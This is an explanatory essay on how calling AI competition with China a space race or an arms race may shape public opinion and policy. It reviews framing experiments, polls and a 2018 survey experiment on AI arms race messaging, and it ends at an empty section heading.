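# Space race or arms race: how the choice of metaphor shapes AI policy

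## What the two metaphors claim, and how a metaphor could change policy

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, above all between the United States and China. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article that ranked the contest at least as high as the space race. Others compared it to an arms race. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted an August 2017 Wired headline about a "New Global Arms Race".

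The space race was the American and Soviet contest of the 1950s and 1960s to reach orbit and then the Moon. An arms race is a military build-up in which each side responds to the other. Analysts disagree about whether either comparison fits AI, and about whether AI competition is a race at all. A separate question is whether the choice of metaphor changes what voters and officials will accept.

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require developers to test frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities before release. If a senator presents such a rule as part of a space race, AI becomes a national project with a visible goal, and the test resembles a launch-pad inspection. Opponents would naturally ask how many weeks the test takes and whether the rival will arrive first. Hardly anyone objects to inspecting a rocket as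 such, and the senator can answer that a public explosion would damage prestige more than a delay would.

Now suppose the senator presents the same rule as part of an arms race, in which the model is a weapon or part of one. Opponents will ask whether China tests its models too, who gets to see the results, and why one side should restrict itself. The senator can also respond differently, by pointing out that armies test weapons before fielding them and that two governments could agree to the same test.

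Real campaigns are often vaguer than either metaphor. The website stopsb1047.com, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for, warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". This frames AI as a race that one country must win, without comparing it to the space race or an arms race.

### Frames and framing effects

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication (the words and images a speaker uses) from frames in thought (what a listener regards as relevant). A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame changes the listener's opinion or choice even though the facts are the same.

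The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option. A second group read that under A 400 people would die, while under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose A.

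Druckman calls this an equivalency framing effect, because the two descriptions are logically identical. In an emphasis framing effect, the descriptions differ but can both be true, and the speaker changes which one the listener thinks about. For example, Americans tend to support more spending on the poor when a speaker presents it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when a speaker presents it as a cause of higher taxes.

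Metaphors for AI are mainly a form of emphasis framing. "AI is a space race" and "AI is an arms race" suggest different facts, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" in the disease problem describe the same outcome. A listener who becomes warier of sharing research after hearing "arms race" may be reasoning sensibly from the suggestion that the research is military. This makes the metaphors harder to study than the disease problem. Even if an experimenter keeps every figure in two texts identical, listeners may still infer different facts from the label, such as who is building the technology and what it is for.

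Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, explain that a metaphor highlights the ways one thing resembles another and hides the rest. Theorists of metaphor would expect people who think of an economic crisis as bad weather to see it as beyond anyone's control, and people who think of it as a disease to look for a cure. A metaphor can also frame a message without being stated. News coverage that dwells on who is ahead in the polls treats an election as a race even if no candidate "runs" or is "neck and neck". In their pooled analysis of 91 studies, Brugman and colleagues found that metaphorical frames shifted political beliefs and attitudes, and did so more when the metaphor shaped the logic of the message than when it lay in individual words. So a speech about milestones and national pride can use a space race frame without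 mentioning the Moon, and a count of how often officials say "arms race" will miss some uses of that frame.

### The two models on six points

Stripped of most of their history, the two models look like this.

| | Space race | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A visible goal, such as landing people on the Moon | None; each build-up prompts another |
| Who runs the programme | A civilian government agency | The armed forces and their contractors |
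| What winning brings | Prestige and discovery | Military advantage, until the rival catches up |
| Secrecy | Limited, since prestige needs an audience | High, since a rival could copy or counter what it sees |
| Place of safety | Part of reaching the goal, under pressure from the calendar | A possible source of weakness, except where an accident could start a war |
| Form of an agreement | Shared rules of conduct and joint missions | Limits on weapons, with inspection |

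AI fits neither metaphor well. In the essay *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former US diplomat, observes that reaching orbit or the Moon gave the public a moment of closure, whereas AI advances continuously. The usual candidate for a finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can handle a wide range of tasks at a human level, but researchers have no agreed definition of it. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that in past arms races, one could tell who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles. AI, he argues, is software, and dozens of private companies are developing it for profit.

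Much American strategic writing combines the two metaphors. Under President Biden, according to Transformer, officials grew interested in the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", the belief that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. This idea takes its finish line from the space race and its stakes from the arms race. That is arguably the most dangerous combination, because competitors have very little reason to spend a month on testing when the contest will end permanently and the winner will gain military supremacy.

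If frames do affect opinion, the table yields some predictions. People who hear the space race frame should favour public money for civilian science, tolerate openness, and grow more impatient with testing as a deadline approaches. They may also lose interest once somebody has won. People who hear the arms race frame should favour defence spending, secrecy and export controls, and should want proof that the rival is following the same safety rules.

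Hostility may matter more to safety than speed does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the states are only moderately hostile to each other, the one that is behind holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The model doesn't include the effect of what states call their rivalry, but if talk of an arms race makes leaders more hostile, it pushes them towards the second case.

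The arms race frame may also make arms control easier to imagine. People who know about nuclear weapons also know about nuclear treaties, and nobody expects to win an arms race the way one wins a race to the Moon. Lewis notes that speakers invoke arms races both to press for more spending and to call for measures against the risks. Several current proposals for AI draw on nuclear precedents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists among them an international monopoly on advanced research, modelled on the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, which would have put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. The space race frame offers a gentler precedent in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but joint missions and shared principles would do little to limit a dangerous capability.

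The arms race frame may win support for an agreement but suggest the wrong kind. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers from Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to count capabilities that come partly from better algorithms. Rendall and colleagues expect that such improvements will eventually let people build very powerful systems on widely available hardware.

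### Three routes from words to policy

The most familiar way a metaphor could change policy is by persuading people. A legislator or voter who had no objection to a testing requirement hears that AI is an arms race, comes to see the requirement as a handicap, and opposes it. Framing research mostly studies this kind of persuasion, and the results suggest that its effects are limited. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people heard competing frames. People debating AI laws usually hear competing frames too, such as the argument that untested models are dangerous.

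The second route is justification, in which a government uses the metaphor to defend a decision it has already made. It might decide to drop a testing rule, perhaps because companies dislike it, and then explain the choice as a necessity of the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) thinks much current talk is of this sort. He coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must abandon safety oversight to win, and he argues that the claim survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. These interests are real, but they are weak evidence of insincerity, because a company may profit from an argument that its executives also believe.

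The third route is to build a coalition or set an agenda without changing anyone's mind about AI. Groups with different aims can unite behind the phrase, or it can move a subject to the top of a crowded list of priorities. Chip makers, defence contractors and legislators worried about China can all support a bill "to win the AI race" while wanting different things from it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the practice to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

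Each route would leave different traces:

- **Persuasion.** When researchers divide people at random into a treatment group, which reads the metaphor, and a control group, which reads a neutral text, the two should differ in the policies they support. Outside the laboratory, the same officials should change position after they meet the frame.
- **Justification.** Memos, drafts or lobbying plans should show that the decision came before the phrase. The same phrase should also turn up in defence of opposite decisions.
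- **Coalition or agenda.** Groups should adopt the wording while keeping their old preferences, and the visible change should be in who signs a letter, which bill gets a hearing or how large a budget grows.

One part of Transformer's history fits the idea of the metaphor as justification fairly well. The Biden administration invoked the race with China when it restricted exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration also invoked the race, but it revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and some of its officials argued that America wins by selling its technology as widely as possible. Because the phrase accompanied both policies, it cannot on its own explain the choice between them. It may still have mattered to each, since a government that cannot find a respectable public reason for a decision may have to abandon it. Even a justification invented afterwards can therefore help a policy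 survive. The useful test is whether the policy would have gone through without the phrase, which historians can seldom judge with much confidence.

### The security dilemma and the case for firmness

All three routes work through domestic politics. Race talk also reaches foreign audiences, and two old theories of international relations give opposite accounts of how they respond.

The first is the security dilemma. One state takes a step that it regards as defensive. Its rival can see the step but not the intention behind it, so it must allow for the worst and responds in kind. The first state takes this response as proof that it was right to worry, and does more. Both end up with larger arsenals and less security, although neither wanted a contest. Rendall and colleagues expect the dilemma to be more severe with AI than it was with planes or missiles, because AI capabilities are so hard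 to measure that each side has to guess how far ahead the other is. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but warn that it may feel compelled to do so if the race narrative becomes widely accepted.

The opposing view is that firmness deters. On this view, some rivals act from ambition, and restraint only leads them to expect that pushing will work. If a state announces that it is determined to stay ahead, and spends accordingly, such a rival will conclude that it can't win and should settle. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case of this kind for AI. He argued that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from strength. Race talk would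 help to rally the public and signal resolve.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to do nothing while the United States acquires a decisive weapon, and requires the American government to use its lead for safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops the first objection. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Those same assumptions would make the race extremely dangerous, because a state about to lose would have a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes.

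This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI has a finish line and that crossing it first brings supremacy. It is a much weaker reply to a moderate supporter of firmness, who thinks AI will be important but not decisive and wants export controls and a larger research budget. That person and the security dilemma theorist disagree about what motivates the Chinese government. Loud talk of winning makes matters worse if the motive is mainly fear, but may help if it is mainly ambition.

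### Race rhetoric where no race exists

The philosopher Stephen Cave and his Cambridge colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the narrative of an AI race from an actual race, and much of the later debate rests on that distinction. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the race rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy" by companies and states. The rhetoric can do harm, however, whether or not there is an actual race.

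Part of that harm is domestic. People who believe they are in a race treat precaution as lost time, whatever the other side is doing. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise argues that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely and discourages dialogue between research groups. The rest of the harm comes from how other countries react, through the security dilemma. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told Sacks's group that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one remark at one meeting, but it describes exactly this mechanism, in which American words weaken the Chinese officials and scholars most likely to favour restraint.

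The argument assumes that the words change what people believe and that those beliefs reach the people who make decisions. Either assumption could be wrong. Chinese planners who watch American chip orders and data centres, and ignore speeches, would respond to the build-up whatever it was called. Critics of race talk also tend to overlook the risk that, if a rival really is racing, a government that avoids the word for fear of starting a race may find out too late that it was already in one.

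## Experiments that change only the label

The closest experimental test of military language against racing language concerns climate change. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) worded a short news article about American plans to cut carbon emissions in three ways. One version described the effort as a war against climate change, another described it as a race against climate change, and the control called climate change an issue. If metaphors persuade, readers of the three versions should form different views of the same plan.

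The researchers also varied the deadline. Some readers learned that the United States meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than 25% by 2025, and that serious harm would follow if emissions did not fall within 10 years. For others, the target date was 2115 and the warning covered 100 years. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, 3,000 Americans took part online. Each read one of the six resulting versions, then answered questions about how urgent it was to cut emissions, how much risk climate change posed, and whether they would change their own behaviour.

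People who read about a war saw more urgency and more risk than people who read about a race, and they were more willing to change their behaviour. These differences appeared with both deadlines. Readers of the war article were also more likely to agree that global warming is real and that humans cause it, although the article offered no extra evidence on either point.

Readers of the neutral version tended to fall between the war and race groups, so calling something a race may make it feel less urgent than using no metaphor. The firm result, however, is the gap between war and race. The experiment doesn't settle how much of that gap comes from war wording raising urgency rather than race wording lowering it.

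Flusberg and colleagues suggest that war words remind readers of death, destruction and struggle, and so make them want to avoid defeat. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure fear or anger, so it remains a conjecture.

### What changed besides the metaphor

Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, reprinted the original war and neutral articles, which makes it possible to compare them line by line. The emissions target, the planned projects and the warnings about extreme weather, disease and economic trouble are identical. These phrases differ:

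| Neutral article | War article |
|---|---|
| "address" excessive energy use | "combat" excessive energy use |
| the "use" of natural resources | the "destruction" of natural resources |
| "this important issue" | "this deadly battle" |
| a situation Americans can't afford "to ignore" | a war they can't afford "to lose" |

Most of these are straightforward swaps, but "deadly" and "destruction" also make the situation sound worse. Readers told that natural resources face destruction get a grimmer description than readers told about their use. Part of the difference between the war and neutral groups may therefore come from that description rather than the metaphor. An experimenter could remove such words, but the test would then be less like real speech, since people who talk of war tend to talk of deadly threats too.

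The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. With about 1,000 readers for each wording, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) can be statistically significant, so a significant result may reflect only a very small change in opinion.

A companion experiment by the same team, *Thinking about the future* (2017), gives some idea of how large such effects are. In response to similar questions, 2,362 Americans rated the urgency of energy reduction on a five-point scale, their concern about 13 possible consequences such as drought, and their willingness to act, for example by paying a carbon charge on goods made from fossil fuels. The text they read described either disaster as approaching them or them as approaching disaster. Climate change seemed more serious when disaster was approaching them, but only by about 0.07 standard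 deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to roughly the 53rd percentile. Readers' existing beliefs about whether fossil fuels warm the planet mattered far more. War and race differ more starkly than these two descriptions, so the effect of choosing between them may well be larger.

Stronger language does not always raise concern. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) describes a survey of 5,137 Americans in which "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" raised no more concern than the familiar terms and may have raised less. Singh and Swanson, in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, presented climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or the environment, and found no overall effect on how important people thought it was. Their result suggests that security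 language does not automatically move opinion.

Flusberg and Thibodeau, two members of the original team, urged caution in *Why is Mother Earth on Life Support?* (2023), noting that the field has few large, systematic and replicable experiments on environmental metaphors.

### Crime, cancer and Covid-19

Much of the confidence that metaphors change policy preferences goes back to a study of crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read about rising crime in a city and propose a solution. Some read that crime was a beast, others that it was a virus. Those who read "beast" were more likely to propose enforcement, such as more police, while those who read "virus" were more likely to look for causes and propose social reform.

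Support for enforcement shifted by 18 to 22 percentage points between the two metaphors, compared with differences of 8 to 9 points between political parties or between men and women. Among Democrats and independents, 63% of answers matched the metaphor. Among Republicans, 49% did, which is about what we would expect by chance if the metaphor had no influence on them as a group.

Officials usually choose from a list of options instead of inventing their own. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave participants a set of solutions to compare, and the metaphors still influenced their choices. Very few participants thought the metaphor was important to their decision, so asking legislators whether a metaphor swayed them is an unreliable way to find out.

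Other researchers failed to find the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four experiments that included a version with no metaphor, and in two of them they also asked for people's preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies. They updated their materials and found an effect again.

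An effect that depends on up-to-date materials can still be real, but it is a poor basis for predictions about a new subject. The pooled analysis by Brugman and colleagues supports the modest claim that metaphors shift political attitudes on average. The shift of about 20 points in the first crime study looks like the high end of what a metaphor can do.

War metaphors have had mixed effects in health studies. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found in 2015 that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to take some precautions. The popular article *Rookie Mistake* cites this result alongside the climate study and gives drinking less alcohol and quitting smoking as examples of such precautions. Both require restraint, which the idea of fighting an enemy does little to suggest. Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021) found that describing Covid-19 as a war had no overall effect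 on Italians' reasoning about the pandemic.

Saving energy is also a form of restraint, yet war wording made people more willing to do it. This may be because the climate article listed energy saving among the country's weapons, so readers knew what fighting would involve. If so, a war metaphor raises support for whatever the speaker presents as part of the fight, and may lower support for precautions that look like a retreat. Support for AI safety testing could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether a speaker presents it as quality control for the country's arsenal or as a delay while the enemy advances.

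### Fear among Republicans, support among Democrats

Gaele and colleagues tested whether military language works best on conservatives. They recruited 126 Americans, half of them liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans. Each participant answered questions about fear and climate policy before and after reading either a war article or a neutral one, both adapted from the 2017 texts.

Support for climate action, on a scale from 7 to 42, rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among those who read the war article and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the neutral one. The difference between those two changes is just under a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats accounted for most of the rise. Republicans became more afraid after reading the war article, but their support for action did not increase significantly. Anger, which the researchers had expected to rise, fell in both groups.

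The study's subtitle, "War metaphors alarm Republicans but Democrats more likely to act", is stronger than this evidence supports. Only 31 or 32 people from each party read each article. A significant change among Democrats and a non-significant one among Republicans do not show that the two parties responded differently, because the difference between their responses may be due to chance. After reading, the war group as a whole was not significantly more afraid than the neutral group.

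The researchers also changed more than the label. They removed the deadlines from the neutral article. In the war article, they kept the 2025 deadline and added exclamation marks and a sentence about keeping "the enemy" away. These edits suited their aim of provoking fear, but they make it impossible to say how much the metaphor contributed.

Even so, the result fits the crime study, in which Republicans also resisted the metaphor. It also shows that alarm does not always lead to support for a policy. About 43% of the Republicans in the sample did not accept that recent climate change is real and mainly human-caused, so a frightening article gave them little reason to support a policy to address it.

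### The same satellite under NASA or the Space Force

A different kind of experiment keeps the technology the same and changes who runs it. Tilley (2025), in *The Effect of Military Incentives on Civil Space Development*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Georgia, asked Americans about a satellite that could photograph small objects on the Earth's surface. This technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Some participants read that civilian scientists at NASA would lead the mission, while others read that generals of the U.S. Space Force would.

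A total of 3,614 people started the survey in the spring of 2024, 2,753 passed an attention check, and the first analysis included 2,383. They rated their support for the mission, their trust in its leaders and their hesitancy about how the satellite would be used, each from 0 to 100. Tilley compared the groups, adjusting for age, sex, education, income, party and knowledge of space.

Support for the mission was only 0.16 points lower under NASA, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so any real difference is probably small. Trust in the leaders was 3.5 points higher for NASA's scientists than for the generals, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). Hesitancy about the satellite's uses was 2.3 points lower under NASA, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). People seem to have judged whether to launch the satellite separately from whom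 to trust with it.

When Tilley asked participants afterwards who had run the mission, a quarter of the Space Force group answered NASA. Such mistakes tend to shrink the measured effect, and the differences in trust and hesitancy did grow when Tilley counted only people who had answered correctly. But people who remember the agency may differ from people who don't, which weakens this check.

In the next stage, participants read a statement from the president endorsing the mission. Tilley then asked whether it made them feel better about the mission, and the NASA group scored 2.1 points higher (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence that a leader's words can create a gap where the choice of agency alone did not, both because of the high p-value and because the president gave the two missions different purposes. NASA's satellite would monitor extreme weather, wildfires and pollution, while the Space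 Force's would gather intelligence on adversaries. Participants may simply have preferred the first purpose.

In the last stage, respondents learned whether the president had told the truth. When a mission the president had called scientific turned out to be military, support was more than 7 points lower and trust in the president more than 8 points lower than when the description was true. The opposite lie, in which a supposedly military satellite turned out to serve science, reduced support by about 4 points and had no significant effect on trust. A government that uses a civilian label as cover for a military project therefore risks losing public support and trust.

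Tilley ran two more experiments with the same participants. One attributed a similar satellite to either India's civilian space agency or its military one. The other attributed a crewed Mars mission to either NASA or an unnamed private company. The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated the first organisation in each pair than the second.

| Comparison | Support | Trust in leaders | Third question |
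|---|---|---|---|
| NASA rather than the Space Force | −0.2 | +3.5 | Hesitancy: −2.3 |
| India's civilian agency rather than its military one | +0.9 | +0.6 | Hesitancy: −1.3 |
| NASA rather than a private company | +2.6 | +6.7 | Confidence in capabilities: +5.8 |

None of the differences for India was significant. Support for India's satellite did rise with how valuable an ally participants considered India, and each additional 10 points on that scale went with about 4 more points of support. Tilley chose India because Americans regard it as fairly neutral, and suspects that China or Russia would have produced stronger reactions. The private company lost more trust than the Space Force did, though Tilley notes that participants may have had Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos in mind.

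### Polls on beating China in space

Neither experiment named a hostile country, but two recent polls did. In *The Next Frontier*, from June 2026, the public affairs firm Global Strategy Group asked 1,000 American voters whether they agreed that the United States must stay at the cutting edge of space exploration and could not let countries such as China or Russia surpass it, even if that meant spending more. Seventy-six percent agreed, including 31% who agreed strongly. The firm concluded that winning a new space race would be a real priority for Americans.

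In October 2024 a different pollster had found much less enthusiasm. Verasight's *Few Americans prioritize beating China back to the Moon* (2024) reports how 1,000 adults answered when asked whether American astronauts should land on the Moon before China's, even if that meant more federal spending on NASA. Only 17% said being first was important even if it cost more. Another 31% called it important but not worth the money, 42% said it was not very important, and 10% did not want to send astronauts to the Moon at all.

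The form of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the polls. Global Strategy Group asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement that combined leadership, hostile rivals and money. Agreeing was the easy answer, and someone who wanted to lead but not to pay had no way to say so. Verasight offered that person a separate option, and almost a third of its sample chose it. The polls also differ in population, subject and date. A voter could care about general leadership in space but not about one Moon landing, and opinion may have changed in the year and a half between the polls.

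Global Strategy Group's results support this explanation. When the firm asked the same voters about spending without mentioning rivals, only 18% said the government spent too little on space, while 37% said it spent the right amount and 22% too much. Even if all of that 18% also agreed with the statement about China and Russia, at least 58% of voters agreed with it without saying that current spending was too low. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so differences in date or sample cannot explain the gap.

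The contrast could mean that mentioning rivals persuaded people to accept higher spending, or equally that they endorsed a patriotic sentence without thinking about the budget. A pollster could test this by randomly assigning voters a spending question that either mentions China or doesn't. Until someone does, the 18% who say spending is too low and the 17% who would pay more to reach the Moon first are probably better measures of support for larger budgets than the 76%.

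When Global Strategy Group asked the same voters to choose, 62% wanted space development to proceed cautiously even if that slowed progress, while 38% accepted taking risks to speed up innovation. By 55% to 45%, they preferred slower development led by government, with more oversight, to faster development led by companies. An electorate can evidently feel competitive and still support safety rules. The firm did not test whether reminding voters of China's progress would have weakened their preference for caution, which is the effect that matters most for AI.

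### From climate and satellites to AI

The climate result is hard to apply to AI, most clearly because the two metaphors have different opponents. In a war against climate change, the enemy is the problem, and winning means solving it. In most talk of an AI arms race, the enemy is China, and winning may mean building the dangerous technology faster. The true counterpart of Flusberg's article would be one about a war against the risks of AI. If war wording strengthens commitment to whatever goal an article sets, it could raise support for safety testing in an article about AI risks and for a larger military AI budget in one about a race with China. Unlike the climate, Chinese officials may also react to speeches about an arms race.

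The race metaphor also means different things for climate change and AI. A race against climate change has a deadline but no rival. The space race had both a goal and a rival, and an arms race adds military imagery to the idea of a race. People rated climate change as less urgent when they read about a race, but space race language could easily have the opposite effect for AI because it implies a foreign competitor.

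Tilley's satellite study is closer to AI in subject, since both technologies are dual-use, but it varies the agency rather than the metaphor. Its results apply to the metaphors only if people who hear "arms race" imagine generals in charge and people who hear "space race" imagine something like NASA. In that case, the arms race frame should somewhat reduce trust in the programme's leaders without much reducing support for the programme. The comparison with NASA also overstates the benefit of a civilian label for AI, because NASA has decades of public goodwill and the companies that build frontier models do not. Tilley's Mars experiment, in which a private company ran the mission, may be the better guide to how people would judge an AI project.

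Party may matter less for AI than it did for climate change, where a large share of Republicans doubted that the problem existed. Doubts about competition with China do not divide Americans by party in the same way. In Global Strategy Group's space poll, 81% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats agreed with the statement about China and Russia.

Participants in all these experiments also read a single text and answered questions immediately, whereas Americans have heard for years that their country is racing China in AI. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the metaphor's effect. It also compromises the control group, because someone who reads a neutral article about AI in 2026 may well think of a race unprompted. An experiment on AI could then find almost no difference between its groups even if years of race talk had already changed the views of both.

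## Survey experiments and polls on an AI race with China

The closest thing to a test of race language about AI is still a survey experiment from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*), two political scientists linked to Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, showed 2,000 American adults different news stories about competition with China, then asked what their government should do.

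All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. According to this opening text, the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Zhang and Dafoe then divided the participants at random into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of these short articles:

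- In the "stay ahead" article, military and technology leaders called for much more spending to keep American AI ahead of China's. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- In the "risk of war" article, prominent thinkers feared that the two countries would rush out military systems they did not fully understand, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It closed with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
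- The "common humanity" article opened with the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents. It closed with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but said that, with proper management, researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China (for example, on joint research and common safety standards) to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The remaining participants in each row below were neutral or didn't know.

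| Article | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% agreed, 14% disagreed | 49% agreed, 16% disagreed |
| Stay ahead | 48% agreed, 17% disagreed | 46% agreed, 19% disagreed |
| Risk of war | 46% agreed, 20% disagreed | 50% agreed, 16% disagreed |
| Common humanity | 50% agreed, 13% disagreed | 51% agreed, 15% disagreed |

Only the risk-of-war article had a statistically significant effect, and only on the first statement. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The 27% matches the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On average, people who had read about a third world war still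 leaned slightly towards investing more.

That drop of about 0.17 points is roughly 0.15 standard deviations, twice the effect of telling people that climate disaster was approaching them. The 95% interval, estimated from the published answers, is very roughly 0.03 to 0.30 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly double the estimate.

The result may also be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons with the control group. If none of the articles had any effect, at least one of the six would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The common humanity article contained the same warning about accidents but had no detectable effect. Musk's quotation may have caused the drop, since he blamed competition itself, while Hawking ended on a hopeful note. But if we treat the two articles as versions of one warning, the average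 drop is about half as large and could plausibly be chance.

### A control group that also read about an arms race

The experiment cannot measure the effect of the phrase "arms race" because all four groups read it. Even the control group saw it in the opening text and again in both policy statements. If the phrase had raised support for military spending by ten points in every group, comparing the groups would not have detected the increase.

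This may also be why the "stay ahead" article did not raise support for military AI. Participants had just read that China was spending billions on autonomous weapons, so another call to keep up may have added little.

No group read about a space race either. A direct test would give people the same paragraph about American and Chinese research and change only whether the research is called a space race, an arms race or competition. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI.

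Researchers have tested many other ways to describe AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews about metaphors that included an amplifier, a telescope, a rigged game and steroids, and on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The experiments were about bias in AI systems, so their messages covered how AI works and whom it harms, and did not mention China.

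A 2025 pilot was closer to the subject. Its 42 participants came from an online community that often discusses AI risk. About half imagined being president and hearing from advisers that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38% of this group authorised it. All participants then estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in various ways over the next 100 years.

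| Form of cooperation | No scenario | After the crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read the scenario, and a combined test found a 4% probability of such a result by chance. This is weak evidence. With about 21 people in each group, two or three unusual answers could produce most of the difference, and members of such a community are not typical voters. The pilot also measured what people expected to happen, which can differ from what they want. Someone may think a treaty is more likely after imagining a near-catastrophe and still oppose it. And the scenario did far more than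 change a label, since it added an emergency, a deadline and a recommendation to attack.

### Spending on weapons while cooperating with China

Zhang and Dafoe's other result may matter more for the debate over metaphors. Participants' support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that stronger support for one always went with weaker support for the other. Among participants who read about the risk of war, the correlation was −0.12, so they were slightly more inclined to treat the two policies as alternatives.

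One explanation is that many people see no contradiction. A country can build up its forces and negotiate at the same time, and someone who fears China's military AI has reason to want both a stronger defence and an agreement. Both statements included a cost, but neither included the risk that investing would make cooperation harder. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning of an arms race should explain this trade-off. Supporters of a firm approach would dispute that the trade-off exists, since they expect strength to make China willing to negotiate.

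Another explanation is that people hadn't thought about the question. Roughly one in eight chose "I don't know", and many others may have picked an answer on the spot, which would pull the correlation towards zero. Some people also agree with most statements in a poll, which would push the correlation up and could hide a trade-off that other respondents see.

Zhang and Dafoe write that 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported military investment. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, because if the two answers were unrelated, that share should be close to the 48% of all participants who supported investment. On either figure, many people supported both.

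Support for military AI is therefore a poor guide to opposition to an agreement. If an experiment finds that the phrase "arms race" raises support for military AI, researchers would still have to measure opposition to an agreement separately, because it could stay the same or rise.

### How many Americans want to lead

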